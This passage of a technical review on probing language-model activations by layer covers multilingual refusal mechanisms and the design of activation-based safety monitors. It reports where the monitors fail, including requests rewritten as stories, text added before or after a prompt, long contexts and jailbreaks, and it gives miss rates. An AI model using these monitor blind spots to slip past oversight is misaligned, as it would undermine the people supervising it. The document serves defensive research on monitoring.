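The paper describes the effect as fading within about two layers, but by its own numbers nearly all of it remains at layer 12. Most of it is gone by layer 14, and at the output the refusal token is slightly less likely than before.

Adding the direction again at every generated token had a much larger effect. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. In a sweep over layers, the harm direction worked for 93% of requests at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14, so it has to be added before the later layers to have much effect.

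Kompella and Mahajan infer that the model builds a refusal over many tokens and can't produce one from the harm signal in a single pass. This is plausible for a model that reasons before answering, but the table supports it only weakly. A log-probability of −38 means the refusal token had practically no chance of coming next, with or without the injection. The model wasn't about to refuse at that point, so the injection could have had little effect on the next token and still have influenced the reasoning that followed. Repeating the single injection just before the final answer would be a fairer test.

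A gradient-based attribution method found that the experts in layer 18 pushed strongly towards refusal (+9.5), while that layer's attention pushed against it about as strongly (−8.9). To check this, the researchers halved the attention output, and the model then refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. The way late layers produce a refusal also seems to differ between languages. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use correlated most with harmful requests. Each Indian language shared 5 to 7 of them with English at layer 11, but only 0 to 2 at layer 18.

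Using separate experts for each language in the late layers could explain why a shared harm signal leads to refusal in one language and compliance in another. The evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet made a model refuse in Tamil by routing Tamil tokens through the English experts. Safe-SAIL's Hindi example fits this explanation because safety features in the late layers were weak, but some features in the middle layers were weak too.

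A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same rise and fall in shared experts. It answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. Kompella and Mahajan ran it without reasoning, so their account of refusals that build up over many tokens is based only on Sarvam-30B.

### Safety features in eight languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied the same question with sparse autoencoders at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. They translated potentially harmful questions about technology from English into seven other languages, let each model answer, and had language models label every answer as harmful or harmless. They computed the mutual information between this label and each feature at the last token of the prompt, which measures how much the feature's value reveals about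 whether the answer will be harmful. They kept the five most informative features for harmful answers and the five most informative for harmless ones.

The labels describe the answers, and all the questions come from a collection of potentially harmful ones. These features therefore predict whether the model will comply, which makes them closer to Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction than to a harmfulness direction. Their signal was near zero in early layers and peaked late. The table gives the peak layers for features of harmful and harmless answers, in that order:

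| Language | Llama (32 layers) | Qwen (28 layers) | Gemma (42 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19, 23 | 21, 25 | 40, 38 |
| Hindi | 26, 31 | 21, 27 | 39, 38 |
| Chinese | 31, 31 | 24, 25 | 28, 33 |

The late peaks are consistent with the finding that Sarvam-30B writes refusals in late layers. They don't contradict the early probes for harmfulness, which measure something different. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also draw conclusions from the order of the two peaks, where harm comes before harmlessness in most languages for Llama and Qwen, and after it for Gemma. But differences of one or two layers on such curves could easily be noise, as the unstable peaks for sentiment suggested earlier.

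The overlap between two languages is the number of features they share divided by the number found in either language. If each has five features and they share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. In Llama and Gemma, much as in Sarvam-30B, overlap was highest in the middle layers and lower towards the end. In Qwen, it was highest in the late layers, where it reached 0.52 between Arabic and Russian for features of harmful answers. Sharing features across languages in the middle layers and having language-specific ones in the late layers is therefore common but not universal.

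The two studies' results for English seem to conflict. In Sarvam-30B, the harm direction for English was close to those for the Indian languages, but in all three of Upadhyaya and Sikdar's models, English safety features overlapped least with those of other languages. This may be partly because the Sarvam-30B study compared harmful with harmless requests, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared harmful with harmless answers. A model could represent harm in English much as it does in Hindi and still use different features to produce its answer. The overlap is also a rough measure, because it uses only five features per language and two languages can rank nearly equivalent features differently. But English was also the most isolated on Upadhyaya and Sikdar's second measure, which compares the directions of the features, so differences in ranking probably don't fully explain the result.

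There is some evidence that safety features in late layers and language depend on each other. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the five features for harmful answers in Hindi, at layer 26 of Llama, 21 of Qwen and 39 of Gemma, all three models gave fewer harmful answers. Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their text in Hindi, while Gemma kept to Hindi. The directions of the switched-off features were similar to those of features for Hindi itself in Llama and Qwen (cosine similarities of 0.52 and 0.54), but not in Gemma (0.04).

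A researcher could connect the two studies by translating matched harmful and harmless requests into several languages, recording one model's answers, and fitting two probes per layer at both the last request token and the last template token. One probe would predict whether the request is harmful, and the other, trained only on harmful requests, would predict whether the model refuses. If the first probe transfers well between languages in the middle layers but the second does not transfer in the late layers, the safety gap arises mainly in the step from recognising harm to refusing. If the first probe transfers poorly, the model's recognition of harm also differs between languages.

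## Checking that a layer curve describes the model

A layer curve depends on the texts, the probe and the test as well as the model. Some curves would look much the same if the researcher replaced the model with a table of word counts, and others would peak at a different layer if the test texts changed. Most of the checks below take little extra work because they reuse texts and activations the researcher already has.

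### Word counts as a baseline

The first check is to fit a logistic regression to word counts from the same training texts, without using the language model, and score it on the same test texts. The counts are usually weighted with TF-IDF, which gives extra weight to words that occur in few texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a classifier reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), so a probe with an AUC of 0.95 on data like this is weak evidence about any layer. The toxicity probe that Palit and colleagues traced to vocabulary features at layer 0 is consistent with this.

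On a plot of the layer curve, the baseline is a horizontal line. Suppose a classifier that uses only word counts from the text reaches an AUC of 0.93, while the probe reaches 0.91 at layer 2, 0.94 at layer 9 and 0.97 at layer 15. The concept can be read better than chance from layer 2, but the probe does not beat the word-count baseline until about layer 9.

The baseline should be trained on as many labelled texts as the probe. For toxicity, the TF-IDF classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* had an AUC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labels and 0.836 with 500, so a baseline trained on too few texts makes the probe look better than it is. The probe and baseline should also be compared on each category separately. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to identify types of reasoning step. The probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models, but not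 for steps that split a problem into parts, which models tend to introduce with stock phrases.

If the baseline does as well as the probe, the model may still represent the concept, and the texts may be too easy. Texts with misleading wording can settle whether it does. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 queries of this kind to test probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three parts of the label right for 60% of the queries, compared with 36 to 39% for baselines using word counts, counts of short word sequences or sentence embeddings from a separate model. For a safety concept, the earlier examples of drowning scenes and film critics would serve the same purpose.

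### Texts that differ in more than the concept

Harmful and harmless texts often come from different collections, which also differ in length, topic and format. One sign of this problem is that probes for unrelated concepts have nearly the same weights, as with the 55 harm probes that all used Alpaca for their harmless examples. A classifier trained on only the number of tokens and the final punctuation mark will often reveal the problem too.

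To check whether a harmfulness probe relies on differences between two text collections, researchers can train a placebo probe to tell the collections apart using only harmless texts. If its layer curve resembles the one for harmfulness, the original curve may mostly describe the collections. Researchers can avoid this by drawing both harmful and harmless texts from every collection, or by comparing only texts that match on the property that might confound the result. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* compared steps from the same part of the reasoning, because some kinds of step may cluster near the start or the end. In Qwen3-8B, AUC was between 0.92 and 0.97 within each fifth of the reasoning, so position alone can't explain the result.

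Some faults show up only when people read the texts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used about 250 pairs of texts for each of 17 concepts. In the original data for exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system), about 72% of the pairs had swapped labels. Human raters later found that the pairs for moral valence contrasted good with bad, although the second text was supposed to be morally neutral. A probe separates good from bad very well, so people can't tell from its accuracy that it has learned a different concept.

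### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by memorising which label goes with which word or name. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how easily a probe can do this. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever that word occurred, so "ran" might always count as a preposition. Because these labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

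They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that take context into account:

| Probe | Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The probe with a hidden layer is hardly more accurate than the linear one but far better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Accuracy is 0.6 points higher at layer 1, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read at layer 1 and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. A linear probe also reached 96.3% on an untrained network that took ELMo's word embeddings as input, so small differences in accuracy can't show which layer represents grammar better.

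For safety concepts, random labels should be assigned to whatever the probe might recognise, such as individual authors. Tam's party probe may have learned to identify authors, because tweets by the same politician were probably in both the training and the test data. One could measure this by assigning each member of Congress a random party, labelling all their tweets with it and repeating the sweep with the same folds. An AUC well above 0.5 would mean that the probe can recognise authors, and the control's layer curve would show at which layers this is easiest. The same test works for the names of extremist groups.

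Researchers often use a weaker control that shuffles the labels text by text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also describes control tasks this way. When Abdelwahab and colleagues randomised their labels, accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer. But a probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that carries over to new texts, so it scores about 50% whether or not the real probe relies on vocabulary. This control can reveal mistakes such as duplicates across the training and test sets, but not shortcuts such as relying on vocabulary.

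Shuffling labels works better as a control when it is done within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help when copied into another run. Activations from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes' AUCs still exceeded the shuffled-label AUCs by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

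Low selectivity is a warning, though, and doesn't prove that a probe is memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe reached 74% on the control task, making it the least selective of those compared, but the study's other evidence suggested that it wasn't memorising. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A model's activations contain the word's identity, which is all that determines the random label. High control accuracy shows that a shortcut is available, and testing on new words, names or authors shows how much the probe depends on it.

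### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is exactly 95% at each of 32 layers, and the researcher measures it on 500 test texts. The standard error at each layer is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about 1 percentage point. The largest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would therefore appear to have an accuracy of about 97%, which is 2 points too high.

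Real layers aren't independent, because every probe is tested on the same 500 texts and the residual stream changes only gradually. A confusing text will fool the probes at most layers. In a simple model, the error in the measured accuracy at layer $l$ is

$$e_l = \text{SE}\left(\sqrt{\rho}\; c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; z_l\right),$$

where $c$ is luck shared by all layers, $z_l$ is luck specific to layer $l$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between layers. If the test set happens to be easy, $c$ raises the whole curve equally and gives no layer an advantage. Only $z_l$ affects which layer wins, so the expected inflation shrinks to $2.07 \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times \text{SE}$. With $\rho = 0.9$, two layers share about 23 of their 25 mistakes, and the best layer looks only 0.6 points too good.

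The correlation reduces the inflation but doesn't make the peak's location more meaningful. All 32 layers are equally good in this example, so any of them can score highest. Because neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones, noise tends to produce a smooth hill rather than a jagged line, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that the peak is real.

To get an unbiased estimate of accuracy, the researcher picks the best layer using validation texts and reports its score on separate test texts. To find out how precisely the peak is located, they can resample the test texts a thousand times with replacement, recompute the curve each time and note which layer scores highest. This takes seconds, since it needs only the stored predictions. If the highest-scoring layer varies from 9 to 24 across the resamples, the researcher reports that range as the location of the peak.

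### How the peak moves with the task and the token

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared the peaks of 617 layer curves from 25 models and 13 datasets, sorting each peak into the first, middle or last third of the model. The models are small, with 66 to 581 million parameters, and most are encoders, in which every token can use information from later tokens as well as earlier ones. The classification token in the table is a special token at the start of an encoder's input.

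| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By what the probe reads** | | | |
| Average of all tokens | 61% | 10% | 29% |
| Last token | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| Classification token | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| Combined vector for two sentences | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| **By task** | | | |
| Classifying a text | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| Classifying a pair of texts | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| Rating similarity | 13% | 40% | 46% |
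| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 34% | 32% |

The early peaks for averages probably reflect vocabulary, as with the ambition probes in Llama-3-8B.

These figures do not separate the effect of the task from that of the readout, because Batra and colleagues used the plain average only for classifying single texts. The readout still made a difference within that task, where 88 of 144 curves peaked in the first third with the average, compared with 33 of 143 with the other readouts. The effect of the task looks weaker when curves that used the average are excluded. Then 23% of the remaining curves for single texts peaked in the first third, compared with 13% for pairs.

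The even split for multiple-choice questions would be expected if the curves were nearly flat and noise determined where each one peaked. Half of the curves for decoder-only models, such as Llama and Gemma, come from a "classification token", which these models don't have. If this means the first token, it can't contain information about the rest of the question, so those 24 peaks are noise.

Batra and colleagues fitted about equal numbers of linear and nonlinear probes but don't report the peaks for each type separately, so it remains unclear whether the peak depends on the type of probe. They also located each peak using the same scores they used to evaluate the probes. They averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not from the choice of test texts.

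These percentages shouldn't be applied to larger models. In the larger models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, probes on averaged tokens did best at about 60% of the depth. But in larger models too, the peak layer depends on the combination of model, task and readout, so it is necessary to check the curve with a second readout.

The wording around a text can also affect probe accuracy. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in sentences, using models including Gemma-4-31B-it. Wrapping the sentence in seven different prompts changed the accuracy of last-token probes by 3 to 5 points, which is more than many layer curves vary across their whole plateau.

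### Autoencoders of unequal quality

A curve that shows the number of sparse features at each layer, or how strongly they activate, also depends on how well the autoencoder works at each layer. If Safe-SAIL's autoencoder at layer 8 reconstructs activations less accurately than the one at layer 17, it may have fewer violence features even if violence can be read from the model's activations equally well at both layers. The curve may partly reflect autoencoder quality if the number of features varies across layers along with the reconstruction error, or with the increase in the model's loss when reconstructed activations replace the originals.

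Fitting the same linear probe to the original activation $x$ and to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at every layer can separate the two explanations. If only the probe on $\hat{x}$ does badly at layer 8, the autoencoder has lost the information. Tam's results for party affiliation show a mild case of this loss. The sparse features did worse than the full vector at layer 18 but not at the last layer, so part of the late rise in the sparse curve comes from the compression.

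### Geometric Evolution Maps

If peaks are unstable, perhaps a different property of the curve should decide which layer to read. Henry published the first version of Geometric Evolution Maps in May 2026. The method follows a concept's direction through the layers and aims to read it where it has settled:

1. At each layer, take the difference of class means at the last token and scale it to length 1.
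2. Divide the distance between the two means by the spread within the classes. This gives a separation score for every layer.
3. Cut the curve of these scores at the valleys between its peaks. A concept has 2.2 segments on average.
4. Take the direction at the end of each segment as the settled one. The next layer is the "handoff layer", where the concept should be read.

These steps don't check whether the direction has stopped turning, as Henry acknowledges in a revision from August 2026. They use the valley in the separation curve as a proxy. The deepest segment also always ends at the last layer, so 45% of all handoff layers fall there by construction. The median handoff for deception, at a relative depth of 0.96, is therefore poor evidence that deception settles late.

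The directions do seem to turn. Henry tested 17 concepts in 29 base models of 70 million to 14 billion parameters. A concept's direction at the start of a segment had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 with its direction at the end. When he estimated a direction twice at the same layer, from separate halves of the texts, the two estimates had a similarity of 0.97 in seven of the models. He made this second comparison at the peak, though, and estimates at the start of a segment are noisier, so the true amount of turning is uncertain. Even so, the apparent turning is another reason to fit a new probe at every layer.

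To test the choice of layer, Henry removed the concept's direction at the handoff layers and measured how much of the separation was left at the end of the model. He then did the same at other layers. The table shows how often the handoff layers left less separation:

| Compared with | Handoff layers did better |
|---|---|
| The peak of each segment | 341 of 493 cases (69%) |
| Other layers at a similar depth | 263 of 493 cases (53%) |
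| Random layers, in 13 models | 169 of 221 cases (76%) |

The second row undermines the first. Removing a direction at a deeper layer leaves the model fewer layers to restore the separation, so deeper layers have an advantage whether or not the direction has settled there. Once Henry matched the depth, the advantage was indistinguishable from chance. The third row has the same problem, because the random layers weren't matched for depth. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over layers at similar depth, but in that comparison Henry removed directions at several handoff layers and only one control layer. He withdrew the claim and carefully explains the error in the paper.

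The results on new texts matter more to someone who only wants to read a concept. In six models, the AUC of the difference of means differed by less than 0.006 between the handoff layer and the peak, and the confidence interval for that gap included zero. Replacing the difference of means with logistic regression at the same layer raised the average AUC from 0.965 to 0.998. In a test on eight models, the method for finding the handoff layer picked the same layer from separate halves of the texts in only 55% of cases.

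Geometric Evolution Maps therefore have no demonstrated advantage over choosing a fairly deep layer. The split-half comparison is still worth using. In Gemma 2 2B, the two estimates of a direction had a similarity of only 0.76, although trained probes could detect the concepts well. With 250 pairs per concept, a difference of means is too noisy to use as a direction in that model, and fixing this requires more texts rather than a different layer.

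### A checklist

For a claim that a concept "lives in" layers 12 to 16, these questions are a reasonable start:

1. Is the claim that the concept is readable, written or used there? A probe's layer curve supports only the first.
2. How far above a word-count classifier does the curve rise, with the same training texts for both?
3. Do both classes come from the same collections, and has anyone read a sample?
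4. Does the probe still work on names, authors and templates that are missing from its training data?
5. Did the researcher choose the layers and measure the score on different texts?
6. How much worse are layers 8 and 20? If the answer is half a point, the range means little.
7. Does another sensible choice of token give a similar range?
8. If the evidence is sparse features, does a probe on the full activation rise at the same layers?

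## Choosing the layers for a monitor

A monitor scores a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It needs a layer where the signal is readable, whether or not the model uses it, so a curve of AUC by layer is the right place to start. But AUC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor runs at only one, and nearly everything it scores is harmless.

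### Base rates

Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $t$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 99% of harmful requests. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 99. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is correct. With a rate of 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 harmless requests, and about 1 alarm in 11 is correct. Catching the one harmful request it missed would barely change either figure. Developers should therefore compare layers by the share of harmful requests the monitor catches from each at a low false-positive rate.

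Such low false-alarm rates are hard to measure on ordinary test sets. At a rate of 0.1%, a monitor raises an average of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless texts, and it takes about 3,000 harmless texts without any alarm to show that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Because almost all real traffic is harmless, a developer can set the threshold at the score that 1 request in 1,000 exceeds, without labelling anything. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set the thresholds for the probe experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in roughly this way, using WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

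### Names, content or intent

A monitor can look for a named entity, for a kind of content such as violence, or for the intent to do harm. Even if each detector worked perfectly, they would disagree on requests like these:

| Request | Named extremist group | Violent content | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which banks did the Red Army Faction rob? | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| What weapons did the rioters of 1863 use? | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |
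| Write a leaflet to recruit for the Red Army Faction. | alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| How do I get my neighbour's son to join our cell? | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |

A journalist might ask the first question and a historian the second. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests name an extremist group, and 10 of those are harmful. Another 90 harmful requests name no group. A perfect name detector raises 1,000 alarms, of which 990 are false, and misses 90 of the 100 harmful requests. Moving it to another layer can't help, because it already detects names perfectly.

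Violent vocabulary causes the same trouble, as when Shah and colleagues' probes reacted to a chef's "cooking weapons". Better training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless training examples included security questions that resemble attacks, a category that covers questions about past incidents, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. On new questions of this kind, their selected probe still raised a false alarm 6.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary coding prompts. Having a full language model read the text doesn't solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same security questions, flagged 14.1% of them.

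Choosing the threshold also means choosing who gets the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. That makes sense for a product with few security researchers as users, but those researchers, and journalists who cover breaches, will get most of the false alarms. Anthropic's probe had a similar weakness, flagging more harmless scientific requests than the company's separate text classifiers did.

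Intent is the best target for a monitor that blocks requests. The monitor's harmless training examples should contain the same names and violent words as the harmful ones. The token position it reads also matters, because activations at the last token of a request tracked harmfulness, while those at a chat-template token after it tracked whether the model would refuse. A monitor that reads the template token could miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

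Names and topics are more useful for deciding what to examine further. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's systems as using a fast topic classifier to decide which content gets a check that takes more computation. A false alarm at that stage wastes some computing time instead of causing an unjustified refusal.

### One layer or several

The simplest monitor reads one layer. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) find the layer where safe and unsafe texts are most separable and fit a linear classifier there, without changing the model. They test the method across eight domains, including law, finance and cybersecurity, and in 16 languages besides English. They report that a single direction separates the two classes and that monitoring activations is more robust than guardrails that rely on generated text.

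A single direction can work well and still leave useful information in other layers. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared the two designs in nine instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using seven safety benchmarks. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt and computed a margin at every layer, which is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side. One version of the margin uses the distances to the two class means,

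$$m_l = \lVert h_l - \mu_l^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert - \lVert h_l - \mu_l^{\text{safe}} \rVert.$$

Another uses a fitted linear probe, and a third compares the activation with its eight nearest neighbours in each class. Geometry-Lite summarises each of the three resulting curves with 13 numbers and feeds all 39 into a logistic regression. For example, if a prompt's margins at five layers are 1, −2, −3, −1 and −2, the summaries include the final margin (−2), the lowest margin (−3) and the share of layers on the unsafe side (0.8).

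The last column of the table gives the average AUC on a benchmark that was missing from the training data:

| Method | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% | AUC, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 34.1% | 68.7% | 0.842 |
| Class-mean scores from all layers | 0.911 | 28.0% | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| Linear probe scores from all layers | 0.954 | 38.5% | 74.7% | 0.889 |
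| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 40.9% | 75.0% | 0.898 |

Using several layers instead of one raises AUC by only about 0.01, but catches about 6 percentage points more harmful prompts at a 5% false-positive rate. Still, none of these monitors is accurate enough to refuse requests on its own. At the base rate used earlier and a 1% false-positive rate, Geometry-Lite would produce about 41 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones per million requests, so only about 1 alarm in 245 would be correct. On the three benchmarks that Sim and Park chose in advance as the hard ones, it caught 20.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, about the same as the best single layer (20.0%).

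The elaborate summaries turn out to be mostly unnecessary. The 21 that describe how far the margins lie on the safe or unsafe side reached an AUC of 0.954 by themselves, and those that describe movement between layers added almost nothing. Simply combining the linear probe scores does about as well as Geometry-Lite. That method is itself one linear probe on the activations of all layers, because

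$$\sum_l c_l\,(w_l \cdot h_l + b_l) = \sum_l (c_l w_l) \cdot h_l + \text{constant}.$$

A monitor that used only distances to class means did worst on familiar benchmarks but matched the combined linear probes on new ones. When the new benchmark was one of the three hard ones, this monitor caught 37.5% of harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 33.8% for the version that used only linear probes and 29.1% for the full Geometry-Lite.

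Sim and Park explain this by how well each method's separation between the classes survives the change of benchmark. On the hard benchmarks, the linear probes kept 31% of the separation they had in training, and the class-mean directions kept 92%. But the probes were fitted to the very prompts used to measure the training separation, so ordinary overfitting accounts for some of the loss. The separations on the new benchmarks themselves were much closer, at 0.85 and 0.95. (The drop in AUC for the single layer may also be somewhat exaggerated, since 0.941 comes from all benchmarks pooled together and 0.842 is an average over separate ones.)

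In the earlier comparisons where the difference of means did much worse than a fitted probe, the test texts were similar to the training texts. A monitor will receive requests unlike its training data, so it is worth fitting both and comparing them on a whole dataset left out of training.

### Layers with different blind spots

Monitoring several layers can also help because different layers fail on different inputs. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues changed the wording around harmful prompts and recorded which layers still detected them. No layer handled every change well in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Text added before a prompt mainly hurt detection in deep layers, while text added after it mainly hurt detection in middle layers.

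They used these differences to choose layers:

1. Fit a small nonlinear probe at each layer and keep the layers with a high AUC.
2. Run each remaining probe on harmful prompts altered in different ways, and record its scores as a profile.
3. Go through the layers from the highest AUC down, skipping any whose profile is too similar to that of a layer already chosen.
4. Fit one classifier to the joined activations of the chosen layers.

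Results for four of the models, on two of the test sets, were:

| Model | Layers chosen | Accuracy, I2P | Accuracy, Labelled | AUC, Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | 1, 3, 6, 8, 14, 20 | 0.880 | 0.837 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-4B (36) | 3, 4, 9, 12, 19, 24, 31 | 0.886 | 0.844 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 1, 4, 7, 12, 16, 21, 28, 32 | 0.957 | 0.845 | 0.714 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32) | 1, 6, 9, 11, 20 | 0.965 | 0.843 | 0.783 |

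I2P contains prompts about nudity, violence, hate and self-harm. Labelled mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic texts. The accuracies on Labelled are high, but the ranking is weak, with an AUC of 0.601, not far above chance. An ordinary text classifier for sexual and other explicit content reached an AUC of 0.843 on the same data, better than any of the multi-layer detectors.

The training data are a likely reason. The harmful class was 1,000 prompts from a collection of sexually explicit descriptions, and the harmless class was 1,000 generated descriptions of scenes at home. A detector trained on these has little chance to learn the difference between a request for help with a crime and a question about crime. The selection method may well be useful, but it should be run again with harmful and harmless examples that match the monitor's purpose. Checking a prompt took about 50 milliseconds,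 so the extra layers add little delay.

### Early or late

Stopping harmful requests at an early layer saves very little computation when such requests are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and requests are of similar length, stopping every harmful one a quarter of the way through the layers saves less than 0.01% of all computation. A monitor on the last layer can still block the entire reply, because the model runs the whole prompt through all its layers before it produces the first word.

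The choice of depth should therefore depend mainly on accuracy. Early layers are good at detecting words, so a monitor that reads them is likely to flag historians for the words they use. By the later layers, the model has done more to combine the words with their context, although the very last layers also prepare the next token. Sim and Park's results suggest that the exact depth matters less than one might expect, since the final layer reached an average AUC of 0.933 and the best single layer 0.941. Because the peak of a layer curve moves easily, there is little reason to move a single-layer monitor from the starting point suggested earlier, 50 to 70% of the depth.

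### Google DeepMind's probe and long contexts

Kramár and colleagues read one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They didn't compare it with other layers, and focused on how to combine the scores of many tokens. Their harmless long prompts were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They inserted harmful requests into similar contexts.

Averaging fails badly on such inputs. Suppose a harmful request of 200 tokens scores 5 per token, and the other 899,800 tokens score −1. The average is −0.999, practically the same as for harmless code. Taking the highest score anywhere in the text finds the request but also causes false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a context of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one that does.

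The selected probe is a compromise. It first passes each activation through a small network to get $y_j$, then takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. For one of its ten heads, the score is

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}},$$

where $v$ and $q$ score and weight the tokens as in the attention-style probe described earlier. A single odd token now has less influence, unless its weight is very large, and a short harmful passage no longer disappears in the average.

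The table gives error rates for this probe, for a linear probe that averages over all tokens, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier:

| Test set | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long code contexts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
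| Security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Harmful inputs missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests in long contexts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe was trained only on short texts and a few conversations. Training an attention probe directly on long contexts gave similar results, missing 1.3% of harmful requests in long contexts, but took 22 times as much compute as training on short texts. The remaining weak spots are in conversations and in requests rewritten as stories, where the full language model is clearly better.

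The linear probe might do somewhat better here with different training settings. On public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, linear probes trained with the same code had a median AUC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings tuned for larger probes. However, better training wouldn't fix the problem of averaging over 900,000 tokens. An attention probe trained only on short texts also missed 87.9% of the harmful requests in long contexts.

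Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The false-alarm rates are consistent with test sets of 149 security questions and 61 conversations, so the 11.5% rate for conversations would mean seven false alarms.

### Anthropic's probe and generated text

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic joined the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and fitted a linear probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attempts in a set of recorded attacks. Probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse.

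This fits Sim and Park's result for the last token of prompts. Google DeepMind's choice of one layer doesn't contradict it, because Kramár and colleagues didn't compare their probes with all-layer probes, which they list as a limitation. Reading every layer takes little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs several hundred thousand operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The analysis cut all texts at 20,000 tokens, though, so it doesn't show how the probe handles the very long contexts in Google DeepMind's tests.

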